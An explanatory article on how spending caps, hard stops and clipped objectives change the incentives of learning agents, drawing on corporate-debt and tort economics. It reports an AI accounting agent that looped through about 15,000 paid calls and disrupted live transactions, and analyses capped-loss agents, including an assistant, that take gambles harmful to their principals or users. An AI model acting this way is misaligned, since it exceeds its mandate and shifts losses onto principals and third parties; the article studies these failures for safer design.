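# Loss caps on learning agents: how budget limits, forced stops and clipped objectives change incentives

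## What a loss cap is and where it sits

A loss cap is a rule that stops a loss, or the record of a loss, from passing a fixed point. A trader's stop-loss order and a casino's table limit are familiar examples. Engineers also put loss caps around learning agents, which are programs that choose actions and adjust how they choose based on the results. The cap usually sits in a wrapper, which is code or a contract around the agent that changes its options, its score or its running time without changing the agent itself. The cap protects the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. It also changes which actions are best for the agent, which can undo some of the protection.

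A case in which nobody had set a cap shows why one is needed. A global financial-services company gave an AI agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent met a corrupted null value (an empty field where the software expected data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another in a loop, and each attempt made more paid calls to an API, the interface through which one program uses another's services. It made over 15,000 calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges, with no attacker involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) relays the details from a news story, Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

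Those figures work out to roughly $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. With a hard cap of $500 and real-time metering, the agent would have stopped after about 150 calls, probably within the first minute.

The bill was only part of the loss. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its loop disrupted live business transactions. A spending cap doesn't count that kind of harm. It would have helped here only because ending the spending would also have ended the loop. An agent that did the same damage in ten cheap calls would have stayed well under the limit. This is why, besides the ceiling, Churchill wants an agent to stop and ask for help when a tool fails, and to be able to propose changes to a ledger but not make them.

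### Alerts and hard stops

Several large providers now offer a cap of the kind that company lacked, but the customer has to choose the right setting. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spend alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard spend limit makes API requests fail once the month's tracked spending reaches a set amount. The hard limit can apply to a whole organisation or to one project. Requests work again when somebody raises the limit or the next monthly cycle begins. Enforcement is not instant, so recorded spending can end slightly above the limit.

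Other providers' hard limits work differently. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a request over a limit returns an error message with the time access resumes. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a separate cap on each developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending. The gateway checks the cap on every request but starts blocking only after a developer has passed it, so the request that exceeds the cap still goes through. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a suspension of API access until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit. Mistral's workspaces have no monthly cap unless someone sets one.

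Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, introduced spending caps later. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, notes that Google Cloud launched its Spend Caps in July 2026. Amazon Web Services followed in September, for a limited number of customers, with a monthly limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month once it is reached. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks hard caps should be the default. He expects that most businesses would rather have their live application return errors than get a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. He would let the rest tick a box that removes the cap and makes them responsible for the further charges.

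Alerts fail mainly because they arrive too late. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud logs an agent's call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. The accounting agent had finished spending within the hour, so an alert based on billing data would have arrived the next day. Automatic blocks can also be late if they rely on the same data, so how strictly they limit spending depends on how quickly it is measured. By one practitioner's estimate, relayed by InfoQ, a burst of calls on a stolen key can run for hours before the block takes effect, long enough to run up a $14,000 bill. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported on a Google Cloud customer who had a $7 budget and woke up to an $18,000 bill. An attacker using a forgotten public key ran up the charges, rather than a runaway agent, but the spending still exceeded both the budget and a $1,400 cap.

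A third arrangement, the automatic refill, looks like a cap but puts no limit on total losses. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing-software firm Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that one of his agents spent $1,000 in a weekend. According to Churchill's *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), whenever the agent's wallet hit zero, the wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 and the agent kept working. The wallet was the agent's bankroll, the stock of money from which it paid its costs, and each charge was a refill, which restores a spent bankroll from outside. The $1,000 was therefore only the size of each instalment. Monthly limits also refill, but more slowly, so an agent that runs all year under a $500 monthly cap can lose $6,000.

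### Four places for a cap

A cap can act on the agent's exposure, on its run, on its score or on its training.

An exposure cap limits how much the agent can put at risk. A trading program that can stake at most $40 on a position, with no borrowing, can't lose more than $40 on it. The ceiling Churchill proposed for the accounting agent works similarly, because a check runs before each paid call and blocks any call that would cross the limit.

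A cap on the run lets the agent act until a running total reaches the limit, then stops it, leaving any task in progress unfinished. Most of the provider limits above are of this kind, as are limits on time or on tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure language model use.

A cap on the score limits the loss the agent learns from without reducing the actual loss. Suppose the designer sets a floor of −$40 and the agent loses $100. The principal's account falls by $100, but the agent learns from a score of −$40. The $60 difference is the excess loss. Designers often have a decent reason for such a floor, such as preventing one rare, extreme result from dominating training.

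A cap on the training update limits how far a single learning step can change the agent. The clipped objective in proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, is meant to do this. Such a cap limits the influence of any one batch of experience, good or bad, so it is not strictly a cap on losses.

### A gamble under each cap

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. A reward is the number that a task or training process attaches to a result, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by expected value alone, so it values $10 for certain the same as a coin toss for $20 or nothing. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward,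 aims for the highest expected score. It is therefore risk-neutral about the score, which may differ from the amount of money the agent makes or loses.

An agent can choose between a safe job that earns $10 and a risky job that gains or loses $100 on a coin toss. The risky job has an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral agent takes the safe job if its score includes the whole result.

If the score has a floor of −$40, a lost toss counts as −$40. The risky job's average score becomes (100 − 40)/2 = $30, so the same agent now takes it. The principal gives up a certain $10 for a job that still averages $0 and loses $100 half the time.

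With the floor in place, the score for a true result *x* is max(*x*, −40), the larger of the two numbers. This payoff is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. For a convex payoff, the average score of a gamble is never lower than the score of the gamble's average result (Jensen's inequality). Here the average score is $30 and the score of the average result is zero. An agent that is risk-neutral about a convex score is therefore risk-seeking about money, at least for gambles that reach past the floor. A toss for plus or minus $30 never reaches the floor, so its average score stays at zero. A toss for plus or minus $200 scores $80 on average, although its average true result is still zero.

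A ceiling on gains has the opposite effect. If the score stops at +$40 and losses count in full, the payoff is concave, and the toss for $100 now averages −$30. Concave means that a straight line between any two points on the graph lies on or below the graph. The agent would turn down some gambles that are good for the principal.

The same gamble has different results when the cap is placed elsewhere. An exposure cap of $40 shrinks the toss to a gain or loss of $40. The toss then averages zero in both money and score, so the agent takes the safe job.

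Whether a cap on the run limits the loss depends on how the loss arrives. If it comes as a single charge of $100, the stop comes too late to save anything. If it builds up in small steps, a stop at −$40 holds the loss to $40. But the stop also ends some runs that would have dipped to −$40 and then recovered, so the risky job's average value does not rise to $30. For a fair gamble that moves up or down in small equal steps, the chance of reaching +$100 before −$40 is 40/140, or 2/7. The average is then 2/7 × 100 − 5/7 × 40 = 0, so the stop limits the worst case without raising the average.

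A cap on the training update leaves the −$100 in the score, so the safe job still pays better. The cap only limits how much one lucky or unlucky toss can change the agent's policy.

### Three questions

These cases, and the ones in later sections, differ in whether the score includes losses beyond the cap, whether the agent can continue after reaching the cap, and who bears the excess.

| Where the cap sits | Does the score register the excess loss? | Does the cap end the agent's future? | Who pays the rest? |
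|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | There is no excess loss | No, unless the stake was the whole bankroll | Nobody |
| Run | Only if the designer charges overshoot and unfinished work to the agent | Yes, until a reset or refill | The principal, and anyone whom the unfinished work harms |
| Score | No | No | The principal, or a third party |
| Training update | Yes, in full | No | The principal, as without a cap |

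The answers for a cap on the run are the least settled, because such a cap can also act as a cap on the score. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps and survives only while its budget lasts. The agent has limited liability because it keeps its gains but can't be held to account for losses larger than its budget, so it observes losses only up to that amount. Although its objective looks risk-neutral, the paper proves that the agent prefers survival to a higher expected reward under some conditions and disregards bad outcomes under others. Knowing that there is a cap therefore isn't enough to predict whether the agent will become more cautious or take more risk.

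Who bears a loss matters mostly to people other than the agent. In the accounting case, the company paid the $50,000, and the other parties to the disrupted transactions bore losses that no spending meter would have recorded.

### Agents that calculate and agents that training has shaped

So far the agent has simply picked the action with the best average score, but there are two quite different routes to that choice.

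One kind of agent computes its best response to the cap. Its model of the task includes the cap, and it chooses the job with the higher average score. If the designer lowers the floor in the example from −$40 to −$90, the risky job's average score drops to $5 and the agent switches to the safe job at once. The two jobs tie at a floor of −$80. The results in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* are about optimal decisions, so they describe this kind of agent.

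The other agent learned under the cap and may have no representation of it. Suppose a training process offers it the two jobs thousands of times with the floor at −$40. The risky job scores $30 on average and the safe one $10, so training raises the probability that the agent picks the risky job. The agent never receives a score below −$40, so a $4,000 loss gives it the same score as a $40 loss. If the designer later removes the floor, the agent keeps favoring the risky job until further training corrects it. Training can also fail to find the best response, for example if the agent tries the risky job twice, loses both times and rarely tries it again.

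Adding a cap to an agent that has already been trained also leaves its habits unchanged. If the financial company had put a $500 limit around its accounting agent, the agent would most likely have behaved as before until it reached the limit, and the cap would have stopped it without affecting its incentives. Agents built on language models may be an exception, because they can read about a limit in their instructions and reason about it without having trained under it. For other agents, a theorem about the best response to a cap predicts a trained agent's behavior only if the agent trained under that cap for long enough to find that response.

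## Limited liability: why a capped loss rewards risk

A floor under an agent's score works like free insurance on every gamble the agent takes. Suppose an action has the true result *R* and the score can't fall below −*b*. Then

max(−*b*, *R*) = *R* + max(0, −*b* − *R*).

The left side is the capped score, and the right side is the true result plus a correction. The correction is zero when the loss is at most *b* and otherwise equals the loss in excess of *b*.

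The correction is the payoff of a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its market price has fallen. An agent whose score caps its losses holds each gamble together with a put on it. Options normally cost money, but the agent gets this one free. Somebody else, usually the principal, loses in money whatever the put adds to the agent's score.

The put is worth more when results are more spread out. If results follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the put adds σφ(*b*/σ) − *b*Φ(−*b*/σ) to the average score, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With a floor of −$40, the average score is about $6 for a standard deviation of $50, $23 for $100 and $61 for $200, although the true average is zero. The agent will also accept a lower true average to get more spread. A gamble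 with a standard deviation of $100 and a true average of −$10 has an average score of about +$17, so the agent prefers it to the break-even gamble with a standard deviation of $50, which has an average score of about +$6.

### Owners who play with borrowed money

Company shareholders have a put of the same kind. When a debt of *D* falls due and the company is worth *V*, they can repay the lenders and keep *V* − *D*. If *V* is less than *D*, they can hand over the company and lose nothing more. Their payoff is max(0, *V* − *D*), the same as that of a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. This is the identity above with *R* = *V* − *D* and *b* = 0, and the lenders supply the put. Merton used this view of shares in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) to work out what a company's debt is worth. In *Model Mind*, a 2004 interview in CFA Magazine, he described the match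 between shares in an indebted company and a call option as an isomorphism, an exact correspondence of structure.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company almost entirely on debt. Part of their answer was that no lender would put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested $10,000. Such an owner would favor ventures with huge payoffs and little chance of success, because he would keep most of the gains while the lenders bore most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker on borrowed money, with one's own loss limited to a tiny stake.

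Economists call this behavior risk shifting. For example, a company that owes $80 might choose between two projects. The safe project leaves it worth $100 for certain, so the owners get $20 and the lenders get $80. The risky project leaves it worth $160 or $20 with equal chances, or $90 on average. The owners then get $80 or nothing, averaging $40, and the lenders get $80 or $20, averaging $50. If the owners switch to the risky project, they gain $20 on average and the lenders lose $30, so the company's average value falls by $10.

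Lenders who expect the owners to choose the risky project pay only $50 for the debt, so the owners end up with $50 in cash and a stake worth $40, a total of $90. They would have had $100 if they could have made a believable promise to choose the safe project. The owners now bear the $10 loss, which gives them a reason to accept monitoring and restrictions in the loan contract. A principal who puts a floor under an agent's score usually takes nothing from the agent in exchange, so the agent gains nothing by committing itself to the safer job.

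The option-pricing formulas shouldn't be applied too literally here, because they depend on the assumption that a company's total value doesn't change with how it raised its money. Jensen and Meckling point out that risk shifting breaks that assumption. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds regardless.

### Injurers who cannot pay

Unlike lenders, accident victims don't choose to take on the risk, and a court can order an injurer to pay them more than the injurer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, care costs *x*, an accident has probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *ℓ*, and the injurer has assets *y*. The best level of care for everyone together minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. If *y* is smaller than *ℓ*, a risk-neutral injurer who must pay for every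 accident minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so takes too little care.

Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5% to 3%. It prevents $2,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But an injurer who can pay at most $30,000 would save only $600 in expected payments, so he skips it. He may also take up activities that cost more than they earn. Suppose the activity earns him $2,500. Even with the precaution, its full cost is $4,000, including $3,000 of expected harm. Without the precaution, he expects to pay only $1,500, so he goes ahead without it.

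Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, even if an accident follows. The same injurer can now spend $1,000 on the precaution to avoid an expected payment of $1,500, so he does. But he still carries on with the activity, because he doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains. Shavell proves more generally that the negligence rule produces efficient care at a lower level of assets than strict liability, which makes injurers pay whether or not they were careful. A comparable rule for a software agent would subtract a modest amount from its score whenever it skipped a required check, whatever the outcome. The deduction would fit inside the cap, so all of it would count against the agent. The rule would require a way to verify whether the agent ran the check.

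A cap can also lead to too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* accepts that this can happen when precautions reduce the probability of an accident, but argues that it never happens when they reduce only the size of the harm. Injurers can overspend on care because a court can't take money they have already spent. Suppose the injurer with $30,000 faces a 50% chance of causing $31,000 of harm and can halve that chance for $9,000. The precaution prevents $7,750 of expected harm, which is less than its price, but the injurer buys it anyway because it lowers his expected total loss from $15,000 to $14,250. Shavell avoided this complication by treating care as effort rather than money. Checks often use up the same budget that an agent stands to lose, so the complication could arise for agents too.

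Insurance can charge the injurer, through the premium, for losses beyond his assets, but Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer won't buy any voluntarily. If he has $30,000 and might cause a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 that he would never have had to find himself. If the law makes him buy full cover and the insurer can observe his care, he takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe it, he has no reason to take any, and accidents may become more common than they were without insurance. Shavell also considers requiring injurers to own a minimum amount of assets. That excludes some who could easily have paid the expected loss, such as the owner of a chemical plant that might do millions of dollars of damage but does $100,000 on average.

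*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the same remedy for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms unable to pay for the harm they might do behave as the theory predicts, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. For an agent, the designer could do the equivalent by subtracting each action's expected excess loss from its score. The average score would then equal the true average again, by the identity. But the designer would need a good estimate of the excess loss, which is hardest to get for rare disasters.

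*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents in legal entities called A-corps, whose human owners would have limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing anonymous agents. The proposal relies on existing legal doctrines that can make owners pay beyond the limit, and it leaves room to increase their liability if experience shows a need. On Shavell's analysis, much would depend on how much money an A-corp had to hold, because the owner of an A-corp with $500 would be in about the same position as an injurer with $500.

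### An assistant with little patience to lose

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* gives a small example of the same distortion in an AI assistant. The assistant's budget is the user's remaining satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The user may end up satisfied (a reward of 10), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). With one round left and a budget of 10, the average rewards are as follows.

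| Action | Possible results | True average | Value of the put | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant picks the extremely detailed one. That answer has the worst possible result of the three, so it gets the most valuable put: it has a 5% chance of losing 100 points, and 90 of those points don't count toward the score. The two answers tie at a budget of 50, so the assistant picks the moderate answer once the budget covers more than half of the worst loss.

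A designer can't fix the problem by punishing the worst outcome more heavily, because increasing a penalty that has already reached the floor doesn't affect the agent's choice. Changing −100 to −1,000 lowers the true average of the detailed answer from 4.5 to −40.5, but its capped average stays at 9 because max(−10, −100) and max(−10, −1,000) are both −10.

Rewards for safer outcomes can still work. Proposition 1 of *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* covers a designer who can attach bonuses to outcomes but not directly to actions. If one action can produce the unwanted outcome and a second action shares no possible outcomes with the first, the designer can choose bonuses so that the best policy has zero chance of producing the unwanted outcome. The proof adds a bonus *s* to every outcome of the second, safe action. As *s* grows, the value of that action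 grows without limit, while the dangerous action receives no bonus.

In the example, asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, an outcome neither answer can produce. A bonus of more than 8 on the neutral outcome therefore makes asking the best choice. But the user's true average falls to 1, compared with 4.5 for the detailed answer that the designer was trying to prevent. The bonus makes sense only if a very dissatisfied user suffers further harm not counted in the −100, a case the paper considers.

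A bonus can reliably prevent the worst outcome at low budgets even if the assistant can't ask for more detail, although the paper claims otherwise. If both outcomes of the moderate answer, satisfied and dissatisfied, earn a bonus of 41 and "very dissatisfied" earns none, the moderate answer averages 48 and the detailed one 47.95, so the assistant gives the moderate answer. This works even though the two answers share an outcome, so the condition in Proposition 1 is sufficient but not necessary. A bonus can work as long as some available action can't produce the unwanted outcome, because that action always earns the bonus and any action that risks the unwanted outcome sometimes misses it.

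The bonus works by giving the assistant something to lose. With a budget of 10 and a bonus of more than 40 at stake, it chooses as it would with a budget above 50, the level at which its options were tied. This works only if the designer can recognise the worst outcome when it happens and withhold the bonus.

### A bettor who doubles after every loss

The assistant's worst outcome came up once in twenty tries. A floor can hide a much rarer and larger loss, which an agent can create through a series of fair bets. For example, a bettor could stake 1 on a fair coin, double the stake after each loss and stop at the first win. With enough credit for ten rounds, the bettor finishes 1 ahead unless all ten tosses lose. That happens with probability 1 in 1,024, and the total loss is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. The average result is (1,023 × 1 − 1 × 1,023)/1,024 = 0.

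If the score has a floor of −10, the average becomes (1,023 − 10)/1,024, or about +0.99, so a fair gamble scores almost as well as a guaranteed gain of 1. With *n* rounds, the average capped score is 1 − 11/2ⁿ. This is 0.66 for five rounds, when the worst loss is 31, and above 0.9999 for twenty rounds, when the worst loss is over a million. Since more credit allows more rounds and so raises the average, an agent maximising this score would keep asking for more credit.

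The agent would not quickly learn from experience to stop doubling. In 100 complete sequences of ten rounds, there is a 91% chance that the losing streak never appears, so even an uncapped agent could easily conclude that doubling is safe. When the streak does appear, the floor weakens the lesson, because the agent records a loss of only 10. Ten ordinary wins recover that loss, but the principal needs 1,023 wins to get the money back.

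An exposure cap of 10 stops the scheme if it applies to the running total of stakes. The bettor can stake 1, 2 and 4, but the cap blocks the next stake of 8 because it would bring the total at risk to 15. A bettor who stops there has a 7 in 8 chance of winning 1 and otherwise loses 7, so both the money and the score average zero. A cap of 10 on each separate stake would allow the stake of 8, as would a rule that stops the run only after losses have reached 10. Under either rule the bettor can lose 15, and if the score still has its floor at −10, the average score is about +0.31.

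### What the general claim needs

People often shorten all this to "capping losses makes agents risk-seeking". The short version depends on several premises, and each of them can fail.

A capped loss encourages risk-taking only if the agent maximises the capped score and can choose between actions whose outcomes vary by different amounts. An agent given its cap only after training may not maximise the capped score. If the available actions differ only in their average outcomes, the floor never makes a worse action score higher than a better one. Loan contracts that restrict a company's projects use this second condition to stop the owner from shifting risk by switching projects.

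The cap also has to be close enough that the agent's losses could realistically reach it. With a floor of −$40 and a bell curve whose standard deviation is $10, the put is worth less than a cent. The floor should be compared with the largest loss the agent can build up before anyone stops it, which may be much larger than the loss from a typical step. The doubling bettor starts with a stake of 1 and a floor of −10. After three losses it is down 7, and losing the next bet, a stake of 8, would take it past the floor.

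Economists have argued most about the premise of risk-neutrality, because human managers usually dislike risk. Stephen Ross argued in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that, contrary to common belief, paying managers in options does not necessarily make them take more risk. Options protect managers from losses, which encourages risk-taking, but they also make managers' wealth more sensitive to the company's results, which discourages risk-averse managers from taking risks. Options also make managers richer, which can either increase or decrease their appetite for risk.

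The added sensitivity from holding more options can make a manager refuse a risk he would otherwise take. Suppose he values money by its logarithm, so an even chance of two amounts is worth the square root of their product to him. He has $100 and an option currently worth $10. A venture is equally likely to raise the option's value by $12 or lower it by $10. He would end up with $122 or $100, a gamble worth $110.45 to him, slightly more than the $110 he has now, so he accepts. With ten such options he has $200, and the venture would leave him with $320 or $100. That gamble is worth about $179 to him, so he refuses.

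Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best investment strategy over time for a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he controls. He sometimes chooses less volatility than he would when investing his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce it further. But as the assets approach zero, the volatility he chooses rises without limit. The usual prediction that a capped loss encourages risk-taking is therefore not a general rule, though it applies strongly to a manager who is close to losing everything. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, acknowledge that the net effect of option grants on risk-averse chief executives is theoretically ambiguous.

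These results are less reassuring about AI agents than they may seem. A pay package of options changes a manager's wealth and his exposure to good results as well as his losses, while a bare floor changes only his losses. The floor raises any of a gamble's results that fall below it and leaves any certain alternative above it unchanged, so it can't make the gamble less attractive by comparison, even to an agent that dislikes risk. At most, risk aversion can keep the agent choosing the safe option despite the floor. For example, if the logarithmic manager has only his $100 and is offered the previous section's job that gains or loses $100, now with a floor of −$40, he values it at $109.54. He still narrowly prefers the safe job, which would leave him with $110.

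A standard reinforcement learning agent isn't even that risk-averse, so it counts the put at its full average value unless the designer builds in some dislike of risk. If a risk-neutral agent is making its last decision and could face losses beyond the floor, it will take the more spread-out of two gambles whenever the increase in the put's value exceeds the drop in the true average, measured before the cap is applied.

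That result depends a good deal on the decision being the agent's last. The assistant in the example had one round left, so it had nothing more to lose by driving the user away. When reaching the cap also cuts off future profits, the agent stands to lose those too (its continuation value), and the same cap can make it more cautious than its principal would like.

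## Ruin and the horizon: when capped agents turn cautious or desperate

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* combines the benefit of capped losses and the drawback of losing future rounds in one model. A reward of *R* changes the agent's budget *b* by max(−*b*, *R*), so the budget never falls below zero. The run ends after a fixed number of rounds, or as soon as the budget reaches zero. The agent knows the odds of each action's outcomes.

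The model generalises one from *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022), in which the agent also has to learn the odds as it goes. The original motivation was a drug trial that stops once the patients' results fall to a limit, which an ethics committee might set beforehand.

The agent's value, meaning the total reward it expects from now on, splits into two parts:

*v*ₜ(*b*) = E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ P(*b′*) *v*ₜ₊₁(*b′*).

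Here E is the average, *b′* is the budget after the round, and the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first part is the capped reward from the previous section, whose free put option encourages risk. The second part is the continuation value, which gives the agent a reason to survive because it gets none of this value once its budget reaches zero.

A simple case shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose a safe action earns *s* for certain, while a risky one gains *g* with probability *p* and otherwise wipes out the budget. If the rest of the run is worth *C* to any agent that survives, the risky action is better when

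*pg* − (1 − *p*)*b* − *s* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side is the risky action's immediate advantage when the agent can lose only *b*. The right side is the chance of ruin times the future value the agent would lose if ruined.

### The coin game

The paper's coin game gives the agent $1 and three rounds. In each round it can flip a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which is equally likely to pay $10 or cost $10. The game stops if the money runs out. Gold's true average is zero, so an agent that had to pay its debts would always choose silver. (A later section covers how language models answered when researchers gave them this game.)

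Backward induction solves the problem by finding the best choice in the last round, then working back through the earlier rounds. The values here are average final budgets, with the starting dollar included and ruin counted as zero.

In the last round, silver turns a budget of *b* into *b* + 1. If *b* is at most 10, gold turns it into either *b* + 10 or zero, for an average of (*b* + 10)/2. Gold has the higher average below $8, and the two coins tie at $8.

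With two rounds left, the agent has either $2 or $11, depending on its first choice. If it has $2, silver leads to $3, which is worth $6.50 because the agent will then flip gold. Gold is also worth $6.50, because half the time it leads to $12, which is worth $13. If the agent has $11, two silver flips would bring it to $13. Gold leads to either $21, worth $22, or $1, worth $5.50, for an average of $13.75, so the agent flips gold again.

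In the first round, gold is worth half of 13.75, or 6.875, and silver is worth 6.5, so the agent starts with gold. The principal's results are very different if the principal has to pay the debts.

| What happens under the agent's plan | Chance | Agent's final budget | Balance with debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold loses | 1/2 | $0 | −$9 |
| Gold wins twice, then silver | 1/4 | $22 | $22 |
| Gold wins, loses, wins | 1/8 | $11 | $11 |
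| Gold wins, loses, loses | 1/8 | $0 | −$9 |
| Average | | $6.875 | $1.25 |

Always choosing silver would have left $4 for certain. The agent's plan has a 5 in 8 chance of leaving a $9 debt, which makes the average debt $5.625, the whole difference between the last two columns.

In whole dollars, an agent with two rounds left prefers silver at $8, $9 and $10, gold at $11, $12 and $13, and silver again above $14. With exactly $10, it chooses silver because a loss would end the game. With $11, it could pay for a loss and still have $1 and one more round, in which it could gamble again mostly at the principal's expense, so it chooses gold. A small top-up, such as from $10 to $11, can therefore make an agent less careful.

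With ten rounds, the agent starts with silver and never switches. Silver throughout is worth $11. Flipping gold first is worth only $10, because it gives the agent a half chance of reaching $11 with nine rounds left, a position worth $20. The inequality above gives the game length at which the agent's first choice changes. With a budget of $1, gold's immediate advantage is 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 and the chance of ruin is one half, so gold is better only if the rest of the game is worth less than $7. Seven more silver flips are worth exactly $7, so the agent is indifferent about its first flip in an eight-round game and prefers silver in a nine-round one.

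In some games of ten rounds or more, a rational agent will flip gold near the end, so *Emergent Risk Awareness* slightly overstates its case when it concludes that no rational agent would flip gold in games that long. The conclusion does hold for the first flip. In a twelve-round game, the agent flips silver ten times and has $11 with two rounds left. At that point, gold is worth $13.75 to the agent and silver $13. If the principal pays the debts, this plan averages $11.50, compared with $13 for flipping silver throughout. From sixteen rounds on, the agent has saved too much by the end for gold to be attractive.

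### Large budgets, long horizons and last chances

The paper's theorems extend these patterns beyond the coin game. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest true average, as if there were no cap. The proof requires a budget that could cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round, so the amount needed falls as the end approaches. This is more than the agent needs; for two rounds of the coin game, the proof requires $20, but the agent prefers silver with any budget above $14.

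The paper gives a condition under which an agent with a small budget and a long horizon picks the action most likely to get it through the next round. That action must improve the agent's chance of survival by enough to make up for the immediate reward it gives up and for any difference in its later budget. The paper argues that the improvement needed shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, because a long future is worth a great deal whatever the agent's budget, and the difference in value between a large budget and a small one should stay small by comparison.

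That argument works only if a poor agent has a dependable way to rebuild its budget. Silver provides one in the coin game, and asking for more detail does the same for the assistant in the previous section. But Riou and colleagues consider bets that win or lose 1 unit, where every option can lose. An agent with *B* units then always has some chance of losing its first *B* bets. A richer agent is less likely to be ruined, and this advantage is worth more in a longer game. So a poor agent may sensibly take more risk in the next round to build a safer budget sooner.

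A second theorem concerns survival over the whole run. An agent that ends in ruin finishes exactly *b* below its current level, whatever happens along the way. If an action and the best play after it give a survival chance of *P* and an average return of *ν* in the runs that survive, the action is worth *Pν* − (1 − *P*)*b*. The agent picks the action with the highest survival chance over a bolder one if the extra chance, multiplied by *b*, is at least the bolder action's lead in *Pν*.

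When the budget is small and the end is near, the agent ignores the size of its losses and picks the action with the largest probability-weighted gain. In the last round, the theorem guarantees this if the bold action's weighted gain exceeds the other's by at least the budget, *b*. Gold's weighted gain is 5 and silver's is 1, so the theorem guarantees the gamble for budgets up to $4. The agent actually gambles with budgets up to $8. Like the other theorems, this one gives a sufficient condition, not the exact point at which the agent switches.

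In the assistant example, the horizon must reach somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds before the assistant stops giving the risky, extremely detailed answer at low budgets. A rough calculation shows why. From a budget of 10, the assistant would need ten questions to gain what one detailed answer usually brings. Caution therefore takes nine extra rounds, which are worth 63 points at about 7 points a round, the average for a moderate answer. The detailed answer has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, which loses about 0.35 points on average for every round still to come. The two losses are equal when about 180 rounds remain. An assistant that expects only thirty more exchanges with a user is far short of the horizon at which it would turn cautious.

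### Losses that jump past the limit

The agent in the coin game is insured for free because it can lose $10 with a budget of only $1, leaving someone else to pay the other $9. If its losses came a cent at a time, there would be almost no debt left for others to pay.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, work out how much this matters. Their agent stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth in every period and wants the highest average logarithm of final wealth. If its wealth falls to a threshold, the run ends and the agent keeps a residual value somewhat below the threshold. When wealth moves continuously, the threshold costs the agent two things: the drop to the residual value times the chance of a stop, and the growth rate times the average time that the stop cuts off. Both the chance of a stop and the time lost rise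 with the stake. The best stake is therefore always smaller than it would be without the threshold, provided that wealth could fall that far in the time available. (The stake without a threshold is the Kelly fraction, which the next section derives.)

A larger stake can benefit the agent only if a loss can take its wealth below both the threshold and the residual value. In one example, the threshold is 100, the residual value is 90 and the agent has 105. With a stake of about 22%, a single loss takes its wealth to about 82, but the rules credit it with 90. The agent gains from the stop, so near the threshold it takes more risk than it would without one. This happened only in a narrow range, where both the agent's wealth and the residual value were close to the threshold.

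This is a reason for designers to check an agent's spending often and limit the size of any single charge. Both measures reduce how far a loss can exceed the cap, which also reduces the incentive to gamble.

The same analysis suggests that a one-off penalty for hitting the limit matters less the longer the agent expects to run, because the agent incurs the penalty at most once, while lost growth accumulates every period. Over very long horizons, the best stake no longer depends on the residual value, and the agent is careful because it could lose future growth rather than because of the penalty.

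### When ruin is coming anyway

The agents discussed so far could avoid ruin by choosing the safe action. An agent with no safe action behaves quite differently, even if it bears every loss in full.

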